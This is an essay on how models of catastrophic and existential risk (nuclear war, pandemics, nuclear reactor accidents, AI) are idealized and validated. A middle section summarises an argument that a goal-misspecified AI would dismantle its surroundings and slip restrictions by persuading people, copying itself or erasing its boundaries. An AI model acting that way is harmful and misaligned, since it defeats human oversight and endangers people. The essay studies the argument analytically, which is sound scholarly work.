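# Idealization and validation in models of catastrophic and existential risk

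## What catastrophe models are and why they are hard to test

Catastrophe models are simplified representations of disasters and of the systems in which disasters begin and spread. Researchers, insurers and governments use them to estimate how likely a disaster is, how much harm it would do and which precautions would help. Researchers can check models of floods and hurricanes against many past cases. They have few or no past cases of nuclear war between major powers, pandemics that kill a large share of humanity, extreme climate change, the collapse of societies or disasters caused by advanced AI, and they cannot ethically cause one to test a model.

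The historical record is compatible with very different chances of a nuclear war this century. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman dates nuclear deterrence from 1955 and treats each of the next sixty-six years as a coin toss, where heads means nuclear war. Every toss came up tails. If the chance of war is the same number $p$ every year, the chance of no war in sixty-six years is $(1-p)^{66}$. This is 94% for a yearly risk of 0.1% and 52% for a yearly risk of 1%, so the absence of war would be unsurprising in either case. Over the next hundred years, however, the lower risk gives about a 10% chance of war and the higher one about 63%.

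Years without nuclear war can rule out high estimates of the annual risk, but not low ones. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman took 10% a year as an upper bound because roughly sixty years had passed without nuclear use in war. At that rate, the chance of such a run would be about 1 in 550. But the record is also consistent with a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, which Hellman gives as comparable to that of an extinction-level asteroid.

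More sophisticated statistics don't solve this problem. *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (2017), by Robert Steward, an Air National Guard officer, reviews attempts to enlarge the sample by counting every pair of states in every year. One of them, by Robert Rauchhaus, concluded that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than pairs in which both sides had them. Steward found this unconvincing because many of the pairs had little reason to fight and because the usual estimating methods fail when the event never occurs in one of the groups. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller corrected the method, but their result depends on whether the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan counts as a war, which is decided by a margin of about a hundred battlefield deaths. If Kargil is excluded, non-nuclear pairs are 1.6 times as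 likely to fight as nuclear pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 30. If it is included, the ratio falls to 0.47, which would make non-nuclear pairs less likely to fight.

Hellman suggests looking at how close each crisis came to war, as well as at whether war broke out. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close, but estimates of how close differ widely. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, looking back twenty-six years after the crisis, put them at up to 1 in 100, as James Scouras reports in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019). Near misses add information, but judging how much each one adds requires a model of how a crisis turns into a war.

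### Terms

A model is a simplified representation that people use to draw conclusions about some part of the world, called the target system. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (2024), add the user as a third element, because the user's intentions determine what the model represents and what it is for. In one of their examples, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a concrete miniature of San Francisco Bay in the 1950s, filled it with salt water and used it to predict the effects of closing off the Golden Gate and turning the Bay into a freshwater reservoir. The closed-off Bay didn't exist, but engineers could check the miniature by comparing its water with the water in the open Bay. Modellers of nuclear war have no comparable system to check their models against.

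The other terms are easiest to see in a simple epidemic model. It divides a population of $N$ people into those who can catch a disease ($S$), those who have it ($I$) and those who have recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The model's parameters are $\beta$ (how fast infection passes between people) and $\gamma$ (how fast infected people recover). Its structure consists of the three groups and the assumption that everyone mixes evenly with everyone else. That assumption is an idealization, because the modeller knows it is false. Modellers who don't know $\beta$ for a new virus face parameter uncertainty. They face structural uncertainty if they don't know whether the model needs another group, such as people who spread the disease without symptoms.

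Verification means checking that the calculations or code do what the model specifies. One check here is that $S+I+R$ equals $N$ at every step, but a program can pass it even if the equations are quite wrong about the disease. Calibration means adjusting parameters until the output fits known data, such as by tuning $\beta$ to the cases of the first month. A good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tuned parameter may reflect temporary conditions. If people were already staying at home that month, $\beta$ reflects their caution, and the forecast will be wrong when they start going out again.

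Validation tests whether a model represents its target well enough for a stated use, such as forecasting demand for hospital beds three weeks ahead in a city whose data weren't used to tune the model. The stated use matters a good deal. Winsberg and Harvard compare models to subway maps, which may ignore distances and curves but mustn't show two separate stations as one dot, since passengers would then try to change trains there. Some philosophers deny that anyone can validate a model of an open natural system.

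A deliberate system is one whose behaviour depends on the choices of people or organisations that can anticipate and respond. A nuclear standoff is an example, because each side's military planners study the other's plans and change their own. An asteroid's orbit, by contrast, is unaffected by anything astronomers publish about it.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that humanity may survive and recover from. The influenza pandemic of 1918 may be an example. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse with no recovery. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition should not be limited to extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some point anyway.

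### Families of model

Models of catastrophic risk fall into several broad families, which researchers can combine. Extrapolation extends the frequency of past events, or the pattern in the sizes of smaller ones, to events larger than any on record. Event chains break an unprecedented disaster into steps that have precedents (a laboratory worker catches a dangerous virus, then containment fails) and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Fault trees do the same for branching routes, with "and" and "or" gates where routes join.

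Physical simulations, such as climate models, solve equations for air, smoke, heat or orbits. Economic and system models link quantities such as output, population and damage, so that a shock to one affects the others. In games and agent simulations, people or programs play the decision-makers. Hellman cites a war game that the commander of US Strategic Command said in 2018 had ended in global nuclear war. Structured expert judgement collects probabilities from specialists using a set procedure. The best-known procedure is the Delphi technique, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons between rounds.

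### How the methods compare

In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013), Tonn and Stiefel argued that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction used a rigorous method suited to the task. They compared seven candidate methods. One of the less familiar is evidential reasoning, in which an assessor judges what each piece of evidence contributes by itself. For example, an assessor might judge that humanity's record of adapting to new environments supports a 30% probability of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% probability of not surviving. The remaining 60% stays unassigned to represent what that evidence leaves uncertain. A formula then combines the contributions from each piece of evidence. Tonn and Stiefel recommended using the methods together.

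Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024, first published in 2019) conducted a larger survey in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded ten methods on rigour (how well a method uses the scant evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and utility for policy and communication.

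| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
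| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar procedures | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Most of the analytical arguments are versions of the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity is likely to last from where people alive today fall in the whole of human history. Bayesian networks extend fault trees by letting the state of one component change the probabilities of others. The table has no separate row for games or agent simulations.

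These grades are informal judgements by Beard and colleagues, and none of them measures how often a method has been right about a catastrophe. Tonn and Stiefel did include "accuracy in other contexts" among their criteria. Bayesian networks score near the top, although when Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly. They also give high marks to adapted large-scale models, but warn that most such models were not designed for catastrophes, so a catastrophic result appears as an outlier and researchers argue over whether it is a real danger or a failure of the model.

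The survey provides stronger evidence about how people estimate these risks in practice. Of the sources it reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments, including every source on AI. Different analysts could also get very different results from the same method. Two analyses of the pandemic risk from laboratory work on influenza used the same simple model, but their probabilities differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

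Researchers kept citing weak estimates when better ones were available. Existential risk researchers widely cite Decker's 1990 estimate for supervolcanic eruptions, though it is higher than most others and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Several sources cite a 2006 working paper by Robert Pisani for a figure on extinction, but Pisani never published it, and Beard and colleagues could find no copy online. Beard and colleagues attribute much of the poor practice to concern for reputation, since stating uncertainty makes an author look less credible and setting out the reasoning makes mistakes easier for others to find.

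Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). His first point was about severity. Beard and colleagues had set out to examine only the probability of a threat, but whether a war or an eruption counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how bad it gets. Baum therefore splits the probability of existential catastrophe from a given event in two:

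$$P_{EC} = P_1 \times P_2, \qquad P_2 = P(S \ge S_T)$$

$P_1$ is the probability that the event happens, and $P_2$ is the probability that its severity $S$ reaches the threshold $S_T$. Estimating $P_2$ is a separate task because $P_2$ depends on how well the survivors cope.

The choice of threshold can swamp everything else. Scouras holds that nuclear war could kill billions and set civilisation back centuries, but that there is no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the earth. On his view $P_2$ is close to zero if $S_T$ is extinction, and may be large if $S_T$ is the collapse of civilisation, which is where Beard and colleagues put it. Two people could agree on every fact about nuclear war and still publish very different figures for its "existential risk". (Scouras's confidence about survival is itself open to question, since the same paper calls the effects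 of nuclear winter highly uncertain.)

Baum also noticed that methods graded well on rigour, uncertainty and utility tended to do badly on accessibility, so better analysis generally takes more effort. Weighted opinion is an exception, since it is hard to carry out and still scores poorly on the other criteria. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted this trade-off but argued that the field could easily improve both the quality and the accessibility of its methods. Their survey supports this claim with evidence that a single hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improves forecasts.

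Baum also argued that a number isn't always necessary. If a precaution reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Both points are sound, but most precautions have some downside, and Beard and colleagues want numbers for setting priorities and for cases where reducing one risk raises another.

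### Three obstacles to testing

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of precedent. Carl Sagan wrote that theories about the end of the world "are not amenable to experimental verification". Bennett, writing in the same collection as Hellman, contrasts this with airline safety and anaesthesia, where accidents and close calls are frequent enough to study and few people intend harm. Investigators in those fields have considerably reduced the number of bad outcomes. For nuclear war there are close calls but no accidents, so nobody can check what fraction of close calls end in disaster.

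A second obstacle is that the system being modeled changes over time, which would remain a problem even with a longer record. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk in the sixty-six years, or about eighty times an average month's share. He still uses a constant yearly risk for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. Pandemic risk changes too, so a century of outbreak data partly reflects conditions that no longer exist. Beard and colleagues cite one author who points to rising laboratory safety standards, which would lower the risk, and another who points to air travel, megacities and factory farming, which would raise it.

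Assessing a risk can also change it. If a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, the model may have been right and the response effective, or the warning may have been a false alarm. Beard and colleagues deal with this by assuming "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing the risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this generally overstates future risk, though they allow that economic development can also make global systems more fragile. When a risk depends on deliberate choices, people's responses to a precaution can also undermine it. Scouras asks whether smaller nuclear arsenals, which would make the worst possible war less destructive, might also make war more likely, since deterrence depends on the fear that any nuclear use could escalate to a holocaust. In Baum's terms, a policy that lowers $P_2$ might raise $P_1$, and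 the absence of nuclear war since 1955 isn't enough to determine by how much.

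## What a model may leave out

A model that compares nuclear arsenals of different sizes while holding the chance of war fixed will always favour smaller ones, because it leaves out any effect of arsenal size on deterrence. That omission might be harmless or might reverse the answer. Every model leaves some things out and distorts others, so identifying an omission or distortion isn't an objection by itself. A critic has to show that the idealization affects the conclusion, and a defender needs some reason to think it doesn't.

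### Reasons to idealize

The philosopher Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealizations by the reason for making them. Galilean idealization means simplifying a problem so that scientists can calculate at all. The idea comes from Ernan McMullin's 1985 writing on Galileo's work on falling bodies. Galileo wanted to know how things fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he studied the least resistant conditions he could get and assumed that a vacuum would give roughly the same result. These simplifications are meant to be temporary. As mathematics and computing improve, scientists put the complications back, and once they can do so, they can no longer justify leaving them out.

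Luo and Chua (2026) discuss one of McMullin's examples in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. In 1913 Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as an electron orbiting a stationary nucleus. He used Newton's mechanics, although the electron is fast enough for relativity to matter. Three years later Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. His version predicted fine detail in the light that hydrogen gives off, and it reduced to Bohr's model for slow electrons. Physicists could then see that Bohr's result had depended very little on ignoring relativity.

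Minimalist idealization is justified differently, because the modeller keeps only the factors that make a difference to the result. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) gives Weisberg's example of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. One version of the model assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure including the collisions wouldn't change the predictions, so scientists have no reason to add them even with better computers. Leaving them out also makes it easier to see what produces the pressure.

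In Weisberg's remaining kind of idealization, modelers use several incompatible models and don't expect any of them to become the single best one. He draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who argued that a model can't have every virtue at once. A more precise model, for instance, tends to be less general. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three models that contradict one another because it has found that this gives the most accurate predictions.

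All of these justifications are harder to establish for catastrophes. The Weather Service can compare its forecasts with the next day's weather, and physicists can measure a thin gas. Nobody has observed nuclear escalation through to its end, so it is harder to show that a model of it contains only the factors that matter. Galilean idealization is the easiest to claim, but it relies on somebody adding the complications later, and a government may have to decide before then.

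Rohwer and Rice argue that Weisberg's list needs a fourth entry, for models that don't aim to represent any real system accurately. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game from evolutionary biology. Animals of the same species often hold back when they fight, which puzzled biologists, because natural selection acting on individuals seemed to favour fighting hard. In the game, two animals compete for a resource worth $V$. Hawks fight until one of them is injured, at a cost $C$ that is greater than $V$. Doves threaten and then retreat if the other animal attacks. Two Hawks each get $(V-C)/2$ on average, a Hawk takes all of $V$ from a Dove, and two Doves share it. If a fraction $p$ of the population are Hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

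$$p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)V = (1-p)\frac{V}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{V}{C}$$

If an injury lowers fitness by five times as much as the resource raises it, the population settles at 20% Hawks, and most encounters involve some restraint. The game assumes an infinite population, random pairing and asexual reproduction, so no real species fits it. It still shows that selection on individuals *could* produce restraint, though not that restraint evolved this way in any particular species.

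Simple models of catastrophe often show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is. For example, a game in which two nuclear powers end up in a war that neither wants shows that such a war is possible. To estimate its yearly probability, an analyst would need information from outside the game about how often real governments are in the situation it describes.

### When full correction is out of reach

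McMullin's account suggests that scientists will eventually correct most idealizations. The philosopher Angela Potochnik, in a 2017 book that Luo and Chua discuss, argues that some are permanent because scientists aren't trying to remove them. Some idealizations help bring out the main causes of a phenomenon, which a more accurate model might obscure. Others reflect limits on computers or human understanding that may never go away. Potochnik also thinks scientists put little effort into showing that what they left out was unimportant. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan add that scientists tend to build models up from something simple and rarely cut down a complete description, so there is no complete version to go back to.

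Luo and Chua concede most of this. Nobody has a complete description of anything, and if using a model required one, physicists in the 1920s would not have been justified in using Bohr's model of the atom, since they didn't know what was inside a proton. But Luo and Chua still think idealizations need to be checked. On their account, a modeller has to show that the model comes close enough, in the respects that matter for its use, to something there is good reason to think more realistic, which can itself be idealized.

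One way to do this is to find a family of models that contains the simple one as a special case. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, ignores both the forces between molecules and the space they take up. The van der Waals equation adds a constant for each ($a$ for the forces and $b$ for the space):

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

As $a$ and $b$ approach zero, the van der Waals equation becomes the ideal gas law. Comparing the two shows that the ideal gas law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is also idealized, since it treats molecules as hard spheres, but it is accurate enough for this comparison.

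Sometimes no such family exists, and scientists have to build a different sort of model to see whether it gives the same result. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularities (roughly, places where the theory breaks down). Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later used different mathematics to prove that singularities arise under much more general conditions, without assuming the symmetry.

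Luo and Chua also describe checking a model against measurements repeatedly as scientists correct its idealizations. Newton's theory of gravity at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit rotates, which shook confidence in it. Alexis Clairaut then carried the same calculation a step further and accounted for the rest. Bohr's model eventually failed this check because some errors remained however much physicists refined it.

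Modellers of an unprecedented catastrophe can't compare successive versions of a model with measurements of the catastrophe. The other two procedures compare a model with another model, so they are only as good as the reasons for thinking the second one is more realistic. In physics, those reasons usually come from well-tested theory. Luo and Chua take all their examples from physics and claim only that the approach may extend further. Someone modelling the collapse of a society can always add detail, but may not be able to tell whether it makes the model more realistic or just more complicated.

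The procedures can fail even with good theory. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, objects to the common view that a model divides into accurate and distorted parts. If a model's assumptions depend on one another, removing one may wreck the model without revealing anything about that assumption. Luo and Chua mention that a result can also jump or go to infinity as a quantity approaches zero. In that case, a very small value isn't interchangeable with zero or with a value ten times smaller. This difference matters a great deal in the next example.

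### A conclusion that depends on one assumption

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that believing existential risk is high this century usually undermines the belief that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Many people who worry about existential risk hold both beliefs, and it seems natural to think the first supports the second.

He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, another philosopher, who has put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Every century that humanity survives has the same value $v$. Every century carries the same risk $r$ of existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, which makes the expected value of the future

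$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only $4v$. At 0.1% it is worth $999v$.

Now suppose that somebody can cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, with no effect on later centuries. The chance of getting through this century goes up by $fr$. Getting through is worth $v$ for this century plus $v(1-r)/r$ for everything after it, which adds up to $v/r$. The gain is therefore

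$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

If the risk is the same every century, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high it is. Halving a 20% risk is worth $0.5v$, where $v$ is the value of one century, and so is halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but later centuries are also more dangerous, so there is less of a future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely can't be worth more than one extra century.

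Next, change one assumption. Let the risk be 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, the centuries after it are now worth $9{,}999v$, and halving the risk gains

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times (v + 9{,}999v) = 1{,}000v$$

This is two thousand times the earlier answer, although the present risk and the effect of the precaution are unchanged. A higher estimate of the danger now also makes the precaution more valuable, as most people would expect. Halving a 2% risk, for example, would gain only $100v$.

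Thorstad calls the falling-risk version the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. More generally, if the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries and the risk afterwards is $r_l$, the gain is

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

The table applies this formula to halving a 20% risk this century, with the gain in multiples of $v$.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
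|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 14 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 135 | 15 | 0.5 |

The gain is large only if the danger is short-lived and followed by very low risk. If the danger lasts one century, each tenfold cut in the later risk multiplies the gain by ten, and the gain grows without limit as the later risk approaches zero. A guess that risk will become "very low" is too rough for estimating the gain, since 0.1% and 0.01% are both very low but give gains that differ tenfold.

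Thorstad also varies other assumptions, and most of them matter far less. If the value of each century grows linearly (the tenth is worth ten times the first), cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth $0.5v$ instead of $0.1v$. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth $4.5v$. If value stays constant, even an action that cut the risk by 90% in every future century would be worth only $45v$. Exponential growth is an exception, because at 20% risk the expected value of the future becomes infinite if each century is at least 25% better than the one before. That is only about 0.2% a year, but it has to continue forever, and Thorstad thinks no one should believe in growth of that kind. He calculates that income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass $10^{100}$ dollars within 110 centuries.

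Most of the disagreement is about whether risk will fall, and how far. Thorstad argues that those who expect a fall usually blame today's high risk on powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still, so by their reasoning risk might well rise. He doesn't claim to know that risk will stay constant. But a constant risk of 20% per century is a bleak assumption. It gives humanity about a 1% chance of surviving twenty centuries, and it implies that nobody learns to manage the danger in all that time.

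Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord suggests that civilisation as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people don't change much. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how this would reduce risk by as much as the argument requires. If unity meant a world government, it would look after less than seven times as many people as India or China does now, since each contains over 15% of the world's people. For a country with 5% of the world's people, the increase would only be twentyfold. Thorstad accepts that this would be an improvement, but he thinks the argument needs one that is orders of magnitude larger.

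Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument using an economic model in which consumption raises risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they shift resources towards safety. Under some conditions, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for falling risk, but he has several objections. People who give high estimates of risk worry mainly about engineered pathogens and AI, and these dangers come from technology much more than from consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, whereas each country would prefer to let others pay for safety.

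Another hope is that humanity will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. This would help with asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligent machine or a deliberately released pathogen. Colonies around distant stars might be safe, but founding them would take many millennia.

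Ord's figure for natural risk, one in 10,000, is the same as the 0.01% assumed for total risk. If natural risk stayed at that level, human-made risk would have to disappear completely for the total to fall to 0.01%.

These replies show that the case for falling risk is incomplete, but they do not show that it is wrong. Thorstad also sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by giving one actor the power to control all the other risks, because he says it raises too many questions for a single paper. That is reasonable, but the argument matters particularly to people who think AI is the main danger.

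The conclusion that reducing risk has only modest value is also sensitive to small probabilities that risk will fall sharply. A person might be 99% confident in the constant-risk version and give 1% to the version in which risk drops to 0.01% after this century. Weighting the two results by these probabilities gives an average gain of about $10v$, nearly all of it from the version that this person thinks is almost certainly false. The falling-risk version needs a probability of only about 1 in 2,000 to contribute as much as the constant-risk version. A sceptic who still concludes that the value is modest has to be extremely confident that risk won't fall so far, or reject letting small probabilities of huge gains dominate a decision. Better estimates of the current risk wouldn't help decide between the versions, because both assume the same level.

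### What a model of AI extinction would need

Thorstad's model can't represent the mechanism of any particular catastrophe. It doesn't need to for his question, but a model used to examine a dispute about the mechanism would. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask which models could help evaluate a common argument that AI would cause human extinction. The disputed claim is that virtually any goal would lead to extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true.

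They explain their approach with a rocket that Alice has built and says will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model used to evaluate Bob's argument must represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon, let the Moon move, and include the travel time, but it needn't be accurate enough to predict the flight. A model with a stationary Moon is no use, however precisely it describes the engine. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a model could meet all of them and still leave out the Moon's diameter.

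The argument about AI has four steps. First, people can't specify exactly what they value. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Third, humans depend on those surroundings and would die if the AI took enough of them apart. Fourth, restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI. To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or discover a new way of manipulating people.

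Each step requires something of a model. A model must meet the first three conditions in the table and at least one of the next four, which correspond to the robot's ways out of the circle. The last two apply to any theoretical model, whatever the argument.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Things people care about aren't basic building blocks of the model | A model whose two actions are "help" and "harm" fails |
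| The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue, fails because most of its parts are inert |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | Coast Runners, a boat-racing game, fails because the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| Other agents or powerful processes respond flexibly to the AI | The Sims fails because its simulated people are too rigid |
| The AI can copy itself | Core War, in which programs fight over a virtual computer, passes |
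| Restrictions on the AI are part of the world it acts in | Thought experiments that place the AI's goal outside the universe fail |
| The world contains possibilities unknown to the designer | Coast Runners passes to a limited degree, because an AI player found an unintended exploit |
| The modeller tried to represent the real subject accurately | Chess passes as a model of the game of chess but fails as a model of medieval war |
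| Experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal | Some variants of poker pass, but the real world fails |

The last condition, solvability, conflicts with most of the others. Poker is simple enough for researchers to have solved some versions of it, but its rules don't let a player use the table as raw material. The real world meets every condition except solvability. Each feature that makes a model relevant to the argument also makes it harder to analyse, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that no model can meet all the conditions. If they are right, theorists can't rigorously evaluate the argument, and the direct way to test it would be to build increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the argument were correct. They conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk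 is real.

If no tractable model meets the conditions, simple models can't settle the argument for either side. An AI may behave well in a simulated world only because the world contains nothing worth dismantling, or destroy everyone in a toy model only because the modeller included a "harm" button and a reason to press it. A lack of formal proof would also be weak evidence about the risk, since proofs would be unavailable whether or not the risk is real.

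"Invisible" is probably too strong, though, because proving that a strategy is near-optimal is a very demanding standard that plenty of useful science doesn't meet. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model too complicated to solve can still serve as a testbed, in which researchers run AI systems and watch what they do. They also suggest splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle, such as whether AI systems with slightly wrong goals tend to gather resources. This seems more promising than waiting for a single model of everything, but researchers would then have to recombine the parts, and Rice's objection applies if the parts interact. The claim under study also concerns only optimisation without any limit, so even a proof of it wouldn't show that real systems will ever become powerful enough for it to matter.

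### Checking an omission

Users who can't test a model as a whole can often still judge a particular omission, and it helps to know which way the omission skews the result. If a model of a disaster leaves out only things that would make the disaster worse, its estimate of the harm is still usable as a minimum. Thorstad's assumption that every century has equal value makes reducing risk look less valuable than it would be if later centuries were better. This favours his conclusion, so he had to check what happens when value grows. Somebody arguing for the opposite conclusion could have left growth out, because the omission would only have weakened their case. Nobody knows which way the constant-risk assumption skews the result, because nobody knows whether risk will fall or rise.

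It also helps to remove an idealization and check whether the result still holds. Luo and Chua cite the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Thorstad's conclusion still holds if value grows linearly, but not if a short period of danger is followed by very low risk. Nobody has done the equivalent check on Aschenbrenner's result. His proof assumes that consumption drives the risk, and Thorstad sees no reason to expect the same proof to work if technology drives it. Until somebody works through that case, we can learn rather little from the result about engineered pathogens or AI. If modellers can't remove the assumptions one at a time, they can compare the result with that of a model built on different assumptions, although both models may contain the same mistake.

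It helps to check first whether the dispute is about the omitted factor. People who disagree about cutting nuclear arsenals often disagree about deterrence. A model that holds the chance of war fixed may be adequate for comparing how many people would die in a large war and a small one. But it can't settle whether to make the cuts, because it assumes they wouldn't change the chance of war, which is the point in dispute.

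## Building a probability from a chain of events

To get a probability from an event chain, an analyst defines the outcome, lists what has to happen on the way to it, gives each step a probability from past cases or expert judgement, and combines them. For a chain of events $A_1$ to $A_n$, the rule is

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n) = P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

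where the bar means "given that". The rule is exact, so any error in the answer comes from the list of steps or from the numbers. A common mistake is to use the probability of a step by itself instead of its probability once the earlier steps have happened.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and traces what could follow. Suppose a cooling pipe in a nuclear reactor breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The tree branches on whether the emergency cooling works and, if it doesn't, on whether the containment building holds. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities along it.

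A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, and analysts often use one to get the number for a branch of an event tree. Emergency cooling might fail if the power fails *or* if both pumps fail. If each pump fails one time in 100 and the power fails one time in 1,000, all independently, the chance that the cooling fails is

$$1-(1-0.001)(1-0.01^2) \approx 0.0011$$

A pipe break would then damage the core about once in 900,000 years. If the containment building fails in one out of ten such accidents, a large release of radiation would happen about once in nine million years. Nobody could run reactors long enough to measure that rate directly, but engineers can test how often pumps fail.

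Since the inputs are uncertain, analysts usually replace each one with a distribution. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input, calculates the answer and repeats this thousands of times to build a distribution for the result. For four steps that each have a median probability of 10% and a 90% range of 5% to 20%, multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives a range from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 625. Beard and colleagues point out that this overstates the uncertainty, because extreme values rarely coincide. If the errors in the four estimates are independent and each distribution is lognormal, the 90% range for the product is only about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 2,500. But if one overoptimistic expert supplied all four estimates, the errors are probably in the same direction and the wider range is more realistic.

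### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led the first large study to apply these methods to nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team analysed two American plants in detail and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

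In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed event trees and fault trees and wanted regulators to rely on them more. But it couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of core melt was too high or too low, and it was certain that the stated error range was too narrow. It blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the team's inconsistent treatment of uncertainty from one step of the calculation to the next.

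Six months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. American power reactors had by then run for a total of roughly 400 reactor-years. The study's central rate implied about a 2% chance of at least one core melt in that time, and the top of its error range implied about 10%. The accident was therefore surprising but didn't refute the estimate, and a single accident gave little basis for a better one.

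The study had done better at ranking the dangers. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, while Rasmussen's team found that smaller leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and Three Mile Island involved both. The fault trees were weaker on what the operators did. They mostly represented failures to act, and included little about wrong actions taken because operators had misunderstood their instruments.

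### When steps share a cause

In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many safety systems at once, including some that were meant to back each other up. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates would have put the chance of losing them together at practically zero.

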